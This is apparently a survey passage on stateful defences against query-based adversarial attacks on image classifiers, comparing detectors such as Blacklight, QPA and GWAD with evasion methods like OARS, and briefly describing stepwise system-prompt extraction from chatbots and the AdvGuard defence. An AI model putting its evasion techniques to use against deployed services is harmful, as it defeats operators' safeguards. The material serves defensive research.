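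$$D(x, y) = \min_{x' \in S_x,\; y' \in S_y} d(x', y')$$

where $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the sets of all pieces of a given size. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 segments of the kind that Blacklight uses, so computing $D$ for one pair of pictures takes over nine million comparisons. A working defence uses a fast approximation instead, such as checking whether a sample of hashed segments match. The approximation can be badly wrong, because a hash matches only if every value in the segment falls in the same bin as before. Two segments can be nearly identical and still count as completely different.

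An attacker can exploit the gap by designing queries that are close to each other under $D$ but far apart under the approximation. Lee and colleagues built a simple attack of this kind on Blacklight's similarity test and combined it with the Boundary attack. The combined attack evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings with far less probing than OARS needs. They show one adversarial example and don't report a success rate, so this establishes that the weakness exists but not how serious it is in practice.

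The finding means that testing a similarity rule with random noise can overstate how hard the rule is to evade. Random noise has to be fairly strong to break enough matches, whereas changes aimed at the approximation can be smaller. An operator who speeds up AdvQDet with approximate search should check for the same problem, since a fast index may miss a stored image that a full comparison would find.

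### A coarse test, then a check on the scores

Phase 1 of Lee and colleagues' design is a modified Blacklight. It sorts colour values into bins 80 units wide instead of 50, and makes the sorting partly random, which they call salted randomised quantisation. The salt is a secret random offset, as in Blacklight. (The published formula draws it from between 0 and 1, which would have almost no effect on a scale of 0 to 255, so the implementation presumably scales it up.) Each value $x$ then has a small chance of moving up one bin:

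$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{w} \cdot \frac{x \bmod q}{q}$$

where $q$ is the bin width and $w$ the number of values in a segment. On CIFAR-10, with segments of 20 values, a value near the top of its bin moves up about one time in 20, and a value in the middle one time in 40.

The defence takes 45 segments of a CIFAR-10 picture, or 75 of an ImageNet picture, and counts how many match segments already on record. It marks the query as similar if more than 33 match for CIFAR-10, or more than 7 for ImageNet. By the formula, random rounding would leave two identical CIFAR-10 pictures agreeing on only a little over a third of their segments, if values fall evenly within the bins. The count should therefore pass 33 only once the record holds several similar queries.

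Phase 1 groups similar queries into series, and a series goes to phase 2 once it contains 15 queries. Phase 2 uses the classifier's scores instead of the pictures. It takes the class predicted for the first query and tracks the probability the classifier gives that class across the series. During an attack these probabilities tend to drift, because each query builds on earlier answers. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in a customer's similar pictures. The operator always has these probabilities, so the check works even if the service returns only hard labels.

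They look for drift with the Ljung-Box test, a standard test of whether the values in a series are related to the values shortly before them. Its statistic for a series of length $n$ is

$$Q = n(n+2) \sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between the series and itself shifted by $k$ places, and $h$ is the largest shift considered. A large $Q$ gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a $Q$ at least that large if the scores were unrelated over time. Phase 2 declares an attack if the p-value is below 0.025.

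If the test uses only a shift of one place and neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.6, 15 queries give a $Q$ of 6.6 and a p-value of about 0.01, so phase 2 flags the series. With five queries, the same correlation gives a p-value of about 0.08, and the series passes. The design therefore waits for 15 queries. In Lee and colleagues' trials on Square, a p-value threshold of 0.025 caught every 15-query attack series and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary ones. A threshold of 0.01 wrongly flagged none but caught only 52% of the attacks.

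Phase 2 lets the operator make phase 1 stricter. A strict phase 1 might pick out 10% of ordinary series, which is far too many to reject. If phase 2 then flags 2.5% of those, only 0.25% of ordinary series are treated as attacks. More attacks get through only if phase 2 misses them.

### How well the two phases work

Lee and colleagues ran OARS against phase 1 alone, with and without the random rounding. The table shows the noise the search settled on, in colour units. The values are the limits of uniformly distributed noise for HSJA and the standard deviation of normally distributed noise for Boundary.

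| Attack and dataset | Blacklight | Phase 1, ordinary rounding | Phase 1, random rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, CIFAR-10 | ±6.5 | ±14.9 | ±13.7 |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| HSJA, ImageNet | ±8.1 | ±20.0 | ±17.9 |
| Boundary, ImageNet | 4.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

Phase 1 roughly doubles the noise, entirely because of the wider bins. Both attacks failed within 50,000 queries on all 20 pictures from each dataset, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. On CIFAR-10, they also failed against Blacklight. Lee and colleagues also write that OARS produces adversarial examples against their design only with a great deal of noise. They presumably mean examples that exceed the perturbation budget, since the success rate was 0%.

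In a test with five ordinary attacks hidden among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills, the full design caught essentially all of the attack queries. Its false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the rate averaged 6% and ranged from 3% to 9% across the five attacks, while Blacklight at its default settings wrongly flagged 42% of the same traffic. A 6% rate would be high for most services, since it means wrongly flagging 60,000 of every million legitimate queries, although few services receive so many near-identical stills.

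The stills in that test were in random order, which favours phase 2 because shuffling removes any drift. The design also flagged none of the series of successive stills, nearly all of which had set off Blacklight at its default settings. This is better evidence, but it depends on what the cameras recorded, since a car driving slowly towards a camera could change the classifier's scores as steadily as an attack does.

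The design also reacts more slowly than AdvQDet, identifying attacks within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, on average. In the undefended runs in *AdvQDet*, Square needed 17 queries on CIFAR-10, so a fast attack could finish before phase 2 has enough scores to examine. To save memory, the defence drops the series that have gone longest without a new query, so on a busy service a slow attack might never accumulate 15 queries in one series.

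An attack gets through if it evades either phase, and nobody has tried an attack designed for this defence. Nobody has adapted the simple attack on Blacklight's similarity test to the salted version, or tried to disguise the drift in the scores.

NES looks like the most important omission. Phase 1 accepts normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 8 units on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues beat Blacklight on the same dataset using the OARS version of NES, with a standard deviation of at least 13. Its noisy queries should therefore pass phase 1 and still be useful to the attacker. Phase 2 may not help much either. In one of their tests of harmless traffic, Lee and colleagues used copies of a single picture with independent random noise, and the design correctly cleared all 200 series. But an attacker estimating a gradient with NES sends very similar queries, and the scores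 may not drift until the attacker starts changing the underlying picture.

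## Judging a series of queries instead of each one

Even when a defence accepts nearly every query in an attack, the series as a whole can reveal the attack, because ordinary customers don't send thousands of pictures that all slightly resemble one another. Li and colleagues, who built Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), tested the OARS version of NES on an ImageNet classifier. It got 97.4% of its queries past Blacklight and succeeded after 3,075 queries. Against PIHA, it got 98.7% through and succeeded after 2,839.

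The attacker can't easily remove the resemblance between queries, because OARS can spread them out only as far as the answers stay useful. A defence can therefore look for weak similarity across many queries instead of strong similarity between two. Lee and colleagues' check judges a series by the correlation over time in the classifier's scores. QPA uses the similarity between pictures, and another defence, GWAD, uses the changes from one picture to the next.

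### Linking each query to its closest predecessor

QPA usually takes its hashes from PIHA and measures how similar two pictures are by the share of hashes they have in common. When a query arrives, QPA links it to the most similar earlier query and records their similarity as the link's weight. If the closest match falls below a minimum similarity, QPA leaves the new query unlinked. The result is a graph, with queries as points and links as the lines between them.

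Li and colleagues set this minimum at the 90th percentile of the similarities among about 1,000 ordinary pictures. They also put those pictures in the store at the start to make customers' queries less likely to end up in the same graph. In their ImageNet test, 84% of ordinary queries had no link. The minimum would be unusable as a rejection threshold because it would turn away the other 16%, but QPA doesn't reject a query merely for having a link. Without a minimum, too many ordinary queries joined the attack's graph. The share of flagged queries that came from an attack fell from about 98% to 29%, and on ImageNet detection failed completely.

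Each new query adds at most one link, so a graph can branch but never form a loop. In an NES attack, the noisy copies should mostly link to the picture the attacker made them from, forming a star. Each further step of the attack starts another star attached to the existing graph.

### Why the score is a sum

QPA gives each graph $G$ a score by adding up the weights $w_e$ of its links:

$$\mathrm{PAS}(G) = \sum_{e \in G} w_e$$

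PAS stands for provenance anomaly score. An average may seem more natural, but OARS makes every link weaker, so an attack can have a lower average than harmless pictures do. It is much harder for the attacker to reduce the number of links. Here is an invented store with eight graphs:

| Graph | Links | Weight of each link | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photo, sent again after cropping | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
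| Three photos of the same beach | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Five pairs of unrelated photos | 1 per pair | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 per pair |
| OARS attack of 41 queries | 40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 12.00 |

The attack has the lowest average and by far the highest sum.

QPA decides whether a sum is suspiciously high with Grubbs's test, which checks whether the largest value in a sample is an outlier. If $N$ graphs have scores with mean $\bar{Y}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

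$$G_{test} = \frac{Y_{max} - \bar{Y}}{s}$$

and the largest score counts as an outlier if

$$G_{test} > \frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N}} \sqrt{\frac{t^2}{N-2+t^2}}$$

Here $t$ is the value that a t-distribution with $N-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/N$. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$, the chance of a false alarm when there are no outliers, to 0.01. Their paper prints the inequality reversed, which would flag the largest score only when it was not unusually large. The condition shown here is the standard one, given in *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. The mistake is probably only in the text, since QPA could hardly have performed as reported with the test reversed.

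In the example, the sums have a mean of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 4.06, so $G_{test}$ is 2.47. This exceeds 2.22, the critical value for eight graphs, so the test flags the attack. QPA then removes the attack's graph and repeats the test. The beach photos now have the highest score, 1.78, but this is below the new critical value of 2.10, so the process stops. With averages instead of sums, the same procedure would flag the cropped photo and the beach photos, then stop without flagging the attack.

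Grubbs's test assumes that the values roughly follow a normal distribution, but most graph scores are zero or tiny and a few harmless ones are fairly large, so false alarms are likely. The test can also miss several attacks at once, because together they raise the mean and the standard deviation. QPA keeps its 20 highest-scoring graphs in memory. If the test covered only those, and three were attacks with equal scores far above the rest, $G_{test}$ would be about 2.3, below the critical value of 2.88, and the test would flag none of the attacks.

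NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* describes a procedure that handles this problem better. In its example, the procedure finds three outliers, while repeated use of Grubbs's test finds none. The problem didn't do much harm in Li and colleagues' trials, though. When they ran four attacks at once, QPA caught 97% of the attack queries if all four targeted the same picture and 94% if they targeted different ones.

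### Checking the shape of the graph

A neural network then analyses the graphs that Grubbs's test picks out. Standard graph neural networks use data attached to the points, but QPA's data are weights on the links. QPA therefore converts each graph into its line graph, in which every link becomes a point and two points are joined if their links shared a query.

The line graph preserves the relevant differences in shape. Fifty noisy copies linked to one picture become 50 points, each joined to all the others. A chain of 51 photographs, each resembling the one before, also has 50 links, but in its line graph no point is joined to more than two others. The network could distinguish the two even if they had the same score. When Li and colleagues removed the network, the false positive rate in tests with HSJA rose from zero to 5.29%.

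The network classifies only graphs with more than 15 queries, because smaller ones have too little structure. Raising this minimum makes its decisions more reliable but lets the attacker collect more answers before the network classifies the graph. If the minimum is too high, QPA misses some attacks.

### How OARS fares against QPA

Across six attacks and four datasets, OARS succeeded an average of 4.08% of the time against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. Li and colleagues attacked 100 pictures for each entry in the table.

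| OARS attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CelebaHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Square | 7% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| HSJA | 10% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| QEBA | 6% | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| SurFree | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who can choose the method would use Square on CIFAR-10 and succeed on one picture in five. Li and colleagues explain that Square and QEBA can fool the classifier within ten queries on some pictures. QPA is not designed to examine a series that short, so it can't detect these attacks.

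For longer attacks, QPA undermines the adapt stage's assumption that the collision rate depends on the noise size. Suppose QPA answers the first 20 queries and then rejects everything that links to them. The CIFAR-10 search for NES sends its first batch with noise of 0.275, gets 20 answers, and lowers its upper limit to 0.275. The other nine batches fail, and the search returns 0.275. But QPA now rejects queries with that much noise too, because they join a series it has already flagged. To escape, the attacker would have to make new queries too different to link to the old ones, and the answers would probably be useless. When Li and colleagues ran the attack from the start of this section against QPA, the attack ran out of usable directions after 614 queries.

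In traffic where 1% of the queries belonged to ordinary attacks, QPA wrongly flagged an average of 0.04% of legitimate queries, compared with 0.17% for PIHA and 0.77% for Blacklight. Blacklight's higher average comes mainly from one MNIST test in which its rate was 13%. Its rate was 0.14% or less in every other test, and on CIFAR-10 it was lower than QPA's for four of the six attacks. QPA's advantage was much larger when the pictures were similar to each other. On frames from YouTube videos of faces, it wrongly flagged 0.23%, while Blacklight flagged 31.68% and PIHA 23.66%.

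Judging a series of queries slows detection. QPA first flagged ordinary attacks after 20.2 queries on average, compared with 5.1 for Blacklight and 5.0 for PIHA. Fifteen extra answers are of little help to an attack that needs thousands, but they matter more for SurFree on CIFAR-10, which needs about 167 queries with no defence. QPA took 45 queries to detect it.

Li and colleagues consider two ways of evading QPA. One is to stop at each rejection and resume after the store is emptied, which happens every 24 hours. They divide the average attack's 6,721 queries by 20 a day and get 333 days. But some attacks need far fewer queries than the average, and by the same arithmetic SurFree on CIFAR-10 would take about four days. The other way is to use larger steps so that the queries are less similar. They say that this makes attacks fail more often and can't remove the similarity completely, which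 is plausible, but they give no figures.

### Looking at the changes between queries

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, don't measure how similar the pictures are at all. Their defence, GWAD (Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection), subtracts each query from the next to get the change $\delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}$, then compares the directions of successive changes:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{\delta_{i-1} \cdot \delta_i}{\|\delta_{i-1}\|\,\|\delta_i\|}$$

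This delta similarity is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

To estimate a gradient, HSJA sends $x + u_1$, $x + u_2$, $x + u_3$ and so on. The changes between successive queries are $u_2 - u_1$ and $u_3 - u_2$, because the picture $x$ cancels out. The noise patterns are equally long and almost exactly at right angles to each other. If their length is 1, the dot product of the two changes is −1 and each change has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the delta similarity is −0.5. NES sends each noise pattern followed by its opposite, so its queries are $x + u_1$, $x - u_1$, $x + u_2$ and so on. The changes are $-2u_1$ and $u_1 + u_2$, and the delta similarity is $-2/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about −0.71.

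Doubling the size of the noise doubles every change but doesn't affect the angles between changes, so the adapt stage of OARS, which adjusts the noise size, has almost no effect on GWAD.

A single value can't show whether traffic is an attack, because ordinary queries also average about −0.49 on CIFAR-10. Unrelated pictures also differ from one another in fairly unrelated directions, so roughly the same geometry applies. But the ordinary values have a standard deviation of about 0.39, while HSJA's should mostly fall within a few hundredths of −0.5. GWAD therefore collects the last 256 values in a histogram with 201 bins and passes it to a small neural network, which classifies the traffic as ordinary or as one of six known attacks.

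Park and colleagues ran the OARS version of NES on CIFAR-10 with four noise settings:

| Noise setting | Success against Blacklight | Detected by Blacklight | Success against GWAD | Detected by GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 95.8% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 94.5% | 3.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.050 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This is what the geometry predicts. The OARS versions of HSJA and QEBA also failed completely against GWAD, and the OARS version of Square succeeded 5% of the time. Against Blacklight, HSJA succeeded 75% of the time, QEBA 98% and Square 96% when adapted with OARS.

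An attacker who knows how GWAD works could try to disturb the angles. Rescaling the noise at random didn't help, as GWAD still detected over 99% of the queries. Varying the noise's average value was more promising, though GWAD's detection rate stayed at 100% until the variation reached 24% of the picture's range of colour values. At 30%, NES succeeded only 10% of the time, but HSJA still succeeded 62% of the time. HSJA may therefore be able to evade GWAD and still succeed.

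GWAD's false positive rate on shuffled photographs was 0% for CIFAR-10 and 0.03% for ImageNet. On successive film frames of people's heads, it was 18%, which is lower than Blacklight's 25% but still far too high for a service that handles video.

### Short attacks and unfamiliar ones

Each delta similarity takes three queries, so filling a histogram with 256 values takes 258 queries. Feng and colleagues' OARS version of SurFree needed an average of 145 to get past Blacklight on CIFAR-10, which is too few to fill the histogram. Park and colleagues didn't test GWAD against that version. They also don't explain how GWAD gets its first values, as Ali and colleagues point out. A shorter histogram might solve the problem. With only 16 values, GWAD still detected all of HSJA's queries and 99.4% of those from another attack. But Park and colleagues don't report false positives for short histograms,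 which should be more common because 16 scattered values from ordinary customers can more easily look like a peak.

Both defences also learn from examples of attacks. Li and colleagues trained QPA's network separately for each dataset, using five series from each attack algorithm, and tested it on the same six algorithms. They didn't leave any algorithm out of training to test whether QPA could detect an attack it hadn't been trained on.

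Park and colleagues trained GWAD on NES, HSJA, Boundary and three other attacks, with ten pictures for each. The detector they trained on CIFAR-10 worked almost as well on ImageNet, and it caught every query from QEBA and SurFree, which weren't in its training set. QEBA is a weak test because it is HSJA with a narrower choice of noise, but SurFree works differently. Square wasn't in the training set either, and it doesn't estimate a gradient, so the geometry that exposes NES and HSJA may not apply to it. Of the four OARS attacks on GWAD, the Square version had the highest success rate, and Ali and colleagues later beat both defences far more often with ordinary Square.

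Better evidence about unfamiliar attacks comes from work on language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts QPA's approach to protect system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a chatbot. An attacker can extract these through a series of questions that each seem harmless, such as asking about the chatbot's guidelines and then their exact wording. The defence, AdvGuard, forms graphs by linking each message to the most similar earlier one, selects the graphs with a high total similarity, and classifies their line graphs with a neural network.

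Nayan and colleagues trained AdvGuard while leaving out one of four families of attack at a time. It caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false positives. However, AdvGuard also checks each message separately, using a classifier trained on a wide range of known extraction attempts, so the series test may not account for the whole result. The classifier helps with short attacks because it can block an obvious request before there is a series to examine.

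### Finding the series in mixed traffic

GWAD compares each query with the two before it, so it depends on attack queries arriving one after another. On a busy service, other customers' pictures separate them, and an attacker can also insert ordinary pictures. Two pictures between successive attack queries are enough that no three consecutive queries include more than one from the attack.

In Park and colleagues' tests, GWAD detected every attack when up to 1.5 ordinary pictures were mixed in per attack query. Detection fell to about 80% with two and to practically zero with ten. Mixing in 2.5 ordinary pictures per attack query raised one hard-label attack from 2,221 queries to 7,095, which would cost only another $5 to $7 at the prices Feng and colleagues quoted.

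GWAD+ adds a filter that compares the outlines in each picture with those in the last 100 queries and passes on only pictures that resemble a recent one. With ten ordinary pictures mixed in per attack query, the filter brought detection back above 99%. Histories of up to 1,000 queries worked equally well, but an attacker could evade even those by sending queries slowly. A service with a million queries a day receives about 1,400 every two minutes. If the attacker sent one query every two minutes, the previous one would have left the filter's history by the time the next arrived, and the filter would discard the new one as harmless. At that rate, an attack of 1,540 queries would take just over two days.

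The filter is also a similarity test, the kind OARS was designed to evade. An attacker could try adding enough noise to change the outlines, although the filter gives no separate signal to measure. Park and colleagues tested GWAD+ only with ordinary attacks. They also extended the filter to keep a separate history for each picture under attack. In preliminary tests that alternated between attacks on two pictures, this version was over 99% accurate.

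QPA handles mixed traffic better because it links similar queries into graphs, regardless of how many other queries arrive in between or which accounts send them. It moves low-scoring graphs from memory to disk, which kept the average check below 15 milliseconds in every test. A slow attack's graph might be moved too, but QPA keeps the stored links for later analysis.

AdvGuard avoids most of the problem by keeping a separate graph for each user's session. This suits conversations, but the operator must know which messages belong together, and Nayan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who split their questions among several accounts. For an image service with cheap accounts, separate graphs would bring back the weakness that let attackers beat OSD.

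## Choosing what to answer when an attack is suspected

Better similarity tests and checks on whole series make detection harder to avoid. An operator can also change what the service sends back after a detection. OARS relies on open rejections. The main alternatives to open rejection differ in what they reveal to an attacker and in how they affect a customer the defence wrongly suspects.

| Response | What the attacker sees | What a wrongly suspected customer gets |
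|---|---|---|
| Reject the query | The verdict on each query | An error message |
| Ban or slow the account | The verdict, at the price of an account or a wait | Loss of service |
| Return the stored answer to a similar query | Identical scores, or a plausible label | Usually the right answer |
| Return a random label or noisy scores | Answers that vary between near-copies | Often a wrong answer, without warning |
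| Return a misleading answer | Answers that look normal | A plausible wrong answer, without warning |

Rejecting a request gives an attacker the most information, but it also lets a customer know that something went wrong and complain. A response that hides the decision from attackers also hides it from customers, so they may not know to complain.

### Making each detection expensive

A ban reveals the verdict just as clearly as a rejection, but the attacker loses an account each time. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied what attackers can do when some queries cost more than others. Their main example is someone trying to get prohibited pictures past a content filter. A query counts as flagged if the filter classifies it as prohibited, whether or not it resembles an earlier one. If every query costs $c_0$ and each flagged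 query costs a further $c_{flagged}$, the attack costs

$$Q_{total} \cdot c_0 + Q_{flagged} \cdot c_{flagged}$$

Ordinary hard-label attacks do badly by this measure. On ImageNet, 54% of HSJA's queries and 84% of Boundary's fell on the flagged side.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries needed to find the decision boundary. A binary search locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance in ten queries, but about five of them get flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues instead start on the permitted side and move towards the original in small steps until the filter flags a query. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. A compromise is to take large steps until one is flagged, then search the interval covered by that last step in small steps. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

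Using the small steps with RayS, a hard-label attack, against a commercial detector of sexual images cut the number of flagged queries from 172 to 79 but raised the total from 225 to 311. Under a rule like Meta's, which restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker would need an estimated 12 accounts instead of 25. For attacks limited by the $\ell_2$ norm, reducing flagged queries required a much larger increase in total queries. A modified version of HSJA made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but at least 350 times as many queries in total.

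Debenedetti and colleagues leave stateful defences out of their study, but an attacker could use the same idea in OARS's adapt stage. In the worked example, the search for NES's noise size caused 15 collisions in its first 100 queries. Suppose the attacker instead starts at 0.5, lowers the noise by 0.05 at a time, sends 20 queries at each size and stops at the first collision. Against the same imaginary defence, every size down to 0.15 would pass and 0.10 would fail, so the search would end after about 160 queries and one collision. The estimate would be less precise, but an attacker who fears a ban would want a safety margin anyway.

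A strict rule would also ban many innocent customers. At Blacklight's false positive rate of 0.2%, a customer who sends 1,000 pictures has an 86% chance of at least one false collision. If the service bans accounts only after seven collisions, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to about 0.5%. This assumes that false collisions are independent, which they won't be for a customer who sends video. But that many collisions per account are enough for the search just described.

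Slowing an account down is gentler. Meta, for example, stops a user from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. But if a defence empties its store of queries every day, the attacker's earlier queries will be gone after a day's wait.

Combining a content filter with a similarity test might work better than using either alone. An attacker who takes small steps to avoid the filter's flags sends successive queries that are very similar, so the similarity test should catch them.

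### Random answers and stored answers

Feng and colleagues considered replacing rejections with random labels or noisy scores, but raised two objections. An attacker could tell from the distribution of the answers whether they are random. A customer who sends the same picture twice might also get a wrong label the second time, which amounts to an adversarial example with zero perturbation.

They didn't test either objection, but the first is easy to work through. The adapt stage needs only the share of a batch that collided. The attacker can pick a picture that the classifier recognises easily and send 20 noisy copies. As long as the noise is too weak to change the true label, all the truthful answers will be the same. On a ten-class service, a random label will match them only one time in ten. The number of labels that don't match therefore gives a good estimate of the collision rate, and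 the binary search can go ahead almost as before.

An attacker can easily average out noise in the scores. In *Counter-Samples*, Bokobza and Mirsky (2024) tested two defences that add random noise to every input, and let the attacker send each query ten times and average the results. On CIFAR-10, averaging reduced the share of Square attacks that failed from 13.6% to 2.2% against one defence and to zero against the other. Repeating a query would cause a collision in a stateful defence, but if the service responds with noisy scores, the attacker can average those too.

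AdvQDet does not test its stored answers separately from the encoder, so the following claims are inferred rather than measured. Stored answers should do customers little harm, because a second copy of a picture should usually get the same answer as the first. How much an attacker learns depends on what the service returns.

With soft labels, the attacker probably learns as much as it would from a rejection. Two different pictures almost never get probabilities that match to the last digit, so an exact match reveals the detection, and OARS could count it as a collision. Rounding the probabilities would hide some collisions, because many truthful answers would then match too.

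A label alone reveals less about whether the answer came from the classifier or the store, because a noisy copy of an easily recognised picture gets the same label from both. Near the decision boundary, stored answers would give every noisy copy the same label, which would spoil HSJA's gradient estimate. The attacker could wrongly conclude that the starting picture was too far from the boundary.

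The attacker can still test whether the defence is reusing stored answers by gradually blending a photograph of a cat into one of a truck and submitting each blend. If the classifier labels each blend itself, the label must change somewhere along the way. If the defence instead saves every query with the answer it returned, each blend inherits "cat" from the one before, and even the unaltered truck photograph is labelled "cat". That result reveals the defence and is itself an adversarial example. The operator can prevent this by comparing new queries only with images that the classifier labelled itself, because the blends soon stop resembling the cat photograph.

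A bad entry in a shared store can still affect other customers. An attacker could build one adversarial example on a substitute model and send it to the service. If it fools the classifier, similar pictures from other customers would get the same wrong label until the store is next emptied.

### Distorting every score

A service can instead distort all its answers slightly, without deciding which queries belong to an attack. It then has no such decision to reveal and needs no record of past queries. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), by a different group from OSD's designers, describes a defence that distorts the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores before the service turns them into probabilities. Square keeps a change only if it makes the margin smaller, and it succeeds when another class scores higher than the original one.

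Their defence, AAA, divides the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$, normally 6, and reverses the order inside each. In its linear version, a true margin $m$ becomes

$$2\tau\lfloor m/\tau \rfloor + \tau - m$$

AAA changes true margins of 5, 4 and 3 to reported margins of 1, 2 and 3. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees it rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. The top class stays the same, so customers get the same labels, and AAA also adjusts the reported confidence to match how often the classifier is right. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a classifier with AAA still labelled 80.59% of pictures correctly after 2,500 queries by the Square attack. With the best earlier defence, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, the figure was 67.44%.

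An attacker's obvious response to the linear version is to keep the changes that raise the reported margin. AAA therefore has a second version that follows a sine curve, so that the reported margin sometimes moves in the right direction and sometimes in the wrong one. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) defeated both versions with an attack that switches direction whenever it stops making progress. The paper's own defence, DLD, divides each interval into narrow bands, and the reported margin follows a rising line in one band and a falling line in the next. The table shows how many of 1,000 ImageNet pictures one classifier still got right after 2,500 queries by the Square attack.

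| Attacker's rule | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only smaller margins | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Sometimes keep a worse picture, less often over time | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

The attacker can adapt to AAA without any rejections, because the lack of progress is a sufficient signal. On this classifier, DLD's lowest result is 66.3%, much better than AAA's, and the pattern was the same on two others.

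DLD's formulas seem to allow a stronger attack, which Fu and colleagues did not try. With their settings, a true margin $m$ between 0 and 6 is reported as either $1.8 + 0.7m$ or $1.8 - 0.3m$. Only the first formula gives values above 1.8, and only the second gives values below it, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which was used and solve for $m$. For instance, a reported margin of 1.0 means a true margin of 2.67. The same method works in the higher intervals and for AAA's linear version. DLD's protection therefore seems to depend on keeping two settings secret, unless the service rounds its scores heavily.

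Neither defence has any effect on hard-label attacks, since the labels don't change.

### Classifying a slightly different picture

Bokobza and Mirsky's own defence, also called Counter-Samples, changes the input instead of the scores. When a query $x$ arrives, the service adds a little random noise and finds the predicted class $\hat{y}$. It then changes the picture to look more like that class by taking a few steps down the gradient of the loss:

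$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t - \alpha \nabla L\big(f(x^*_t), \hat{y}\big)$$

The operator pushes every query back towards its predicted class and gives the customer the classifier's answer for the altered picture. The operator has the model's weights and can calculate exact gradients, while the attacker has only estimated gradients for moving away from that class. One step works almost as well as ten, which saves computation because each step needs an extra pass through the model to calculate the gradient.

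According to the journal version of *Counter-Samples* (2025), the defence raised the average failure rate of ten attacks from 3.5% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 13% to 74.7% on ImageNet, and lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But in the 2024 version, Square still succeeded on about half of the pictures in both datasets. Most of the benefit against hard-label attacks comes from the added noise. For example, HSJA failed 48.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the full defence and 48.4% with noise alone.

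Averaging ten copies of each query barely helped the attacker against Counter-Samples. Multiplying NES's step size by ten cut its failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 76.4% to 20.4%. On ImageNet, doubling the step size cut the failure rate from 65.8% to 38.3%, but multiplying it by ten raised the rate to 75.9%. Bokobza and Mirsky did not test OARS. OARS's version of NES already takes unusually large steps on CIFAR-10, so it might do well against Counter-Samples without any rejections to learn from.

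### A defence that learns when to mislead

Ilias Tsingenopoulos and colleagues combine a stateful defence with misleading answers in *The Adaptive Arms Race*. They treat attack and defence as a turn-based game in which neither side sees the other's full state. The attacker sends a query, and the defence either answers truthfully or returns the second most likely class. In their simulation, half of the queries come from ordinary users.

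Both the attacker and the defence can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher reward. The defence compares queries using a neural encoder. It draws a sphere around the last query it judged to be part of an attack and misleads the sender of any new query that falls inside. That new query then becomes the centre. The defence learns only how to set the radius, which it chooses again for each query. Its reward rises when it catches attack queries and falls when it misleads ordinary users.

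The attacker learns the settings of two hard-label attacks, HSJA and BAGS. For HSJA, it learns how far away to place the noisy copies, how many to make and how long a step to take. BAGS is a relative of Boundary that biases its search towards smooth noise and towards areas where the starting picture and the original differ. The attacker learns its two step sizes and the strength of each bias. The reward is based mainly on getting closer to the original picture. If these settings aren't enough, the attacker also learns how strongly and how often to rotate, crop or brighten the queries, which resembles query blinding but with feedback.

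The table gives attack success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Each attack had 5,000 queries to find an image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 from the original that the model would assign to a particular wrong class.

| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learned | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Misleading answers, fixed radius | 0% | 7% |
| Learned | Misleading answers, fixed radius | 93% | 85% |
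| Learned | Misleading answers, radius policy learned and then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Earlier learned attack, frozen | Misleading answers, retrained | 0% | 0% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Learned | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
| OARS | Misleading answers, trained on another attack | 0% | 50% |
| OARS | Misleading answers, retrained on OARS | 0% | 5% |

The results don't show that the learned attack would beat OARS against a service that openly rejects queries, as Blacklight normally does. The simulated service never openly rejects a query, so OARS had to treat every answer other than the target class as a rejection. Many of those answers were truthful, and treating them as rejections would have caused errors in its binary search.

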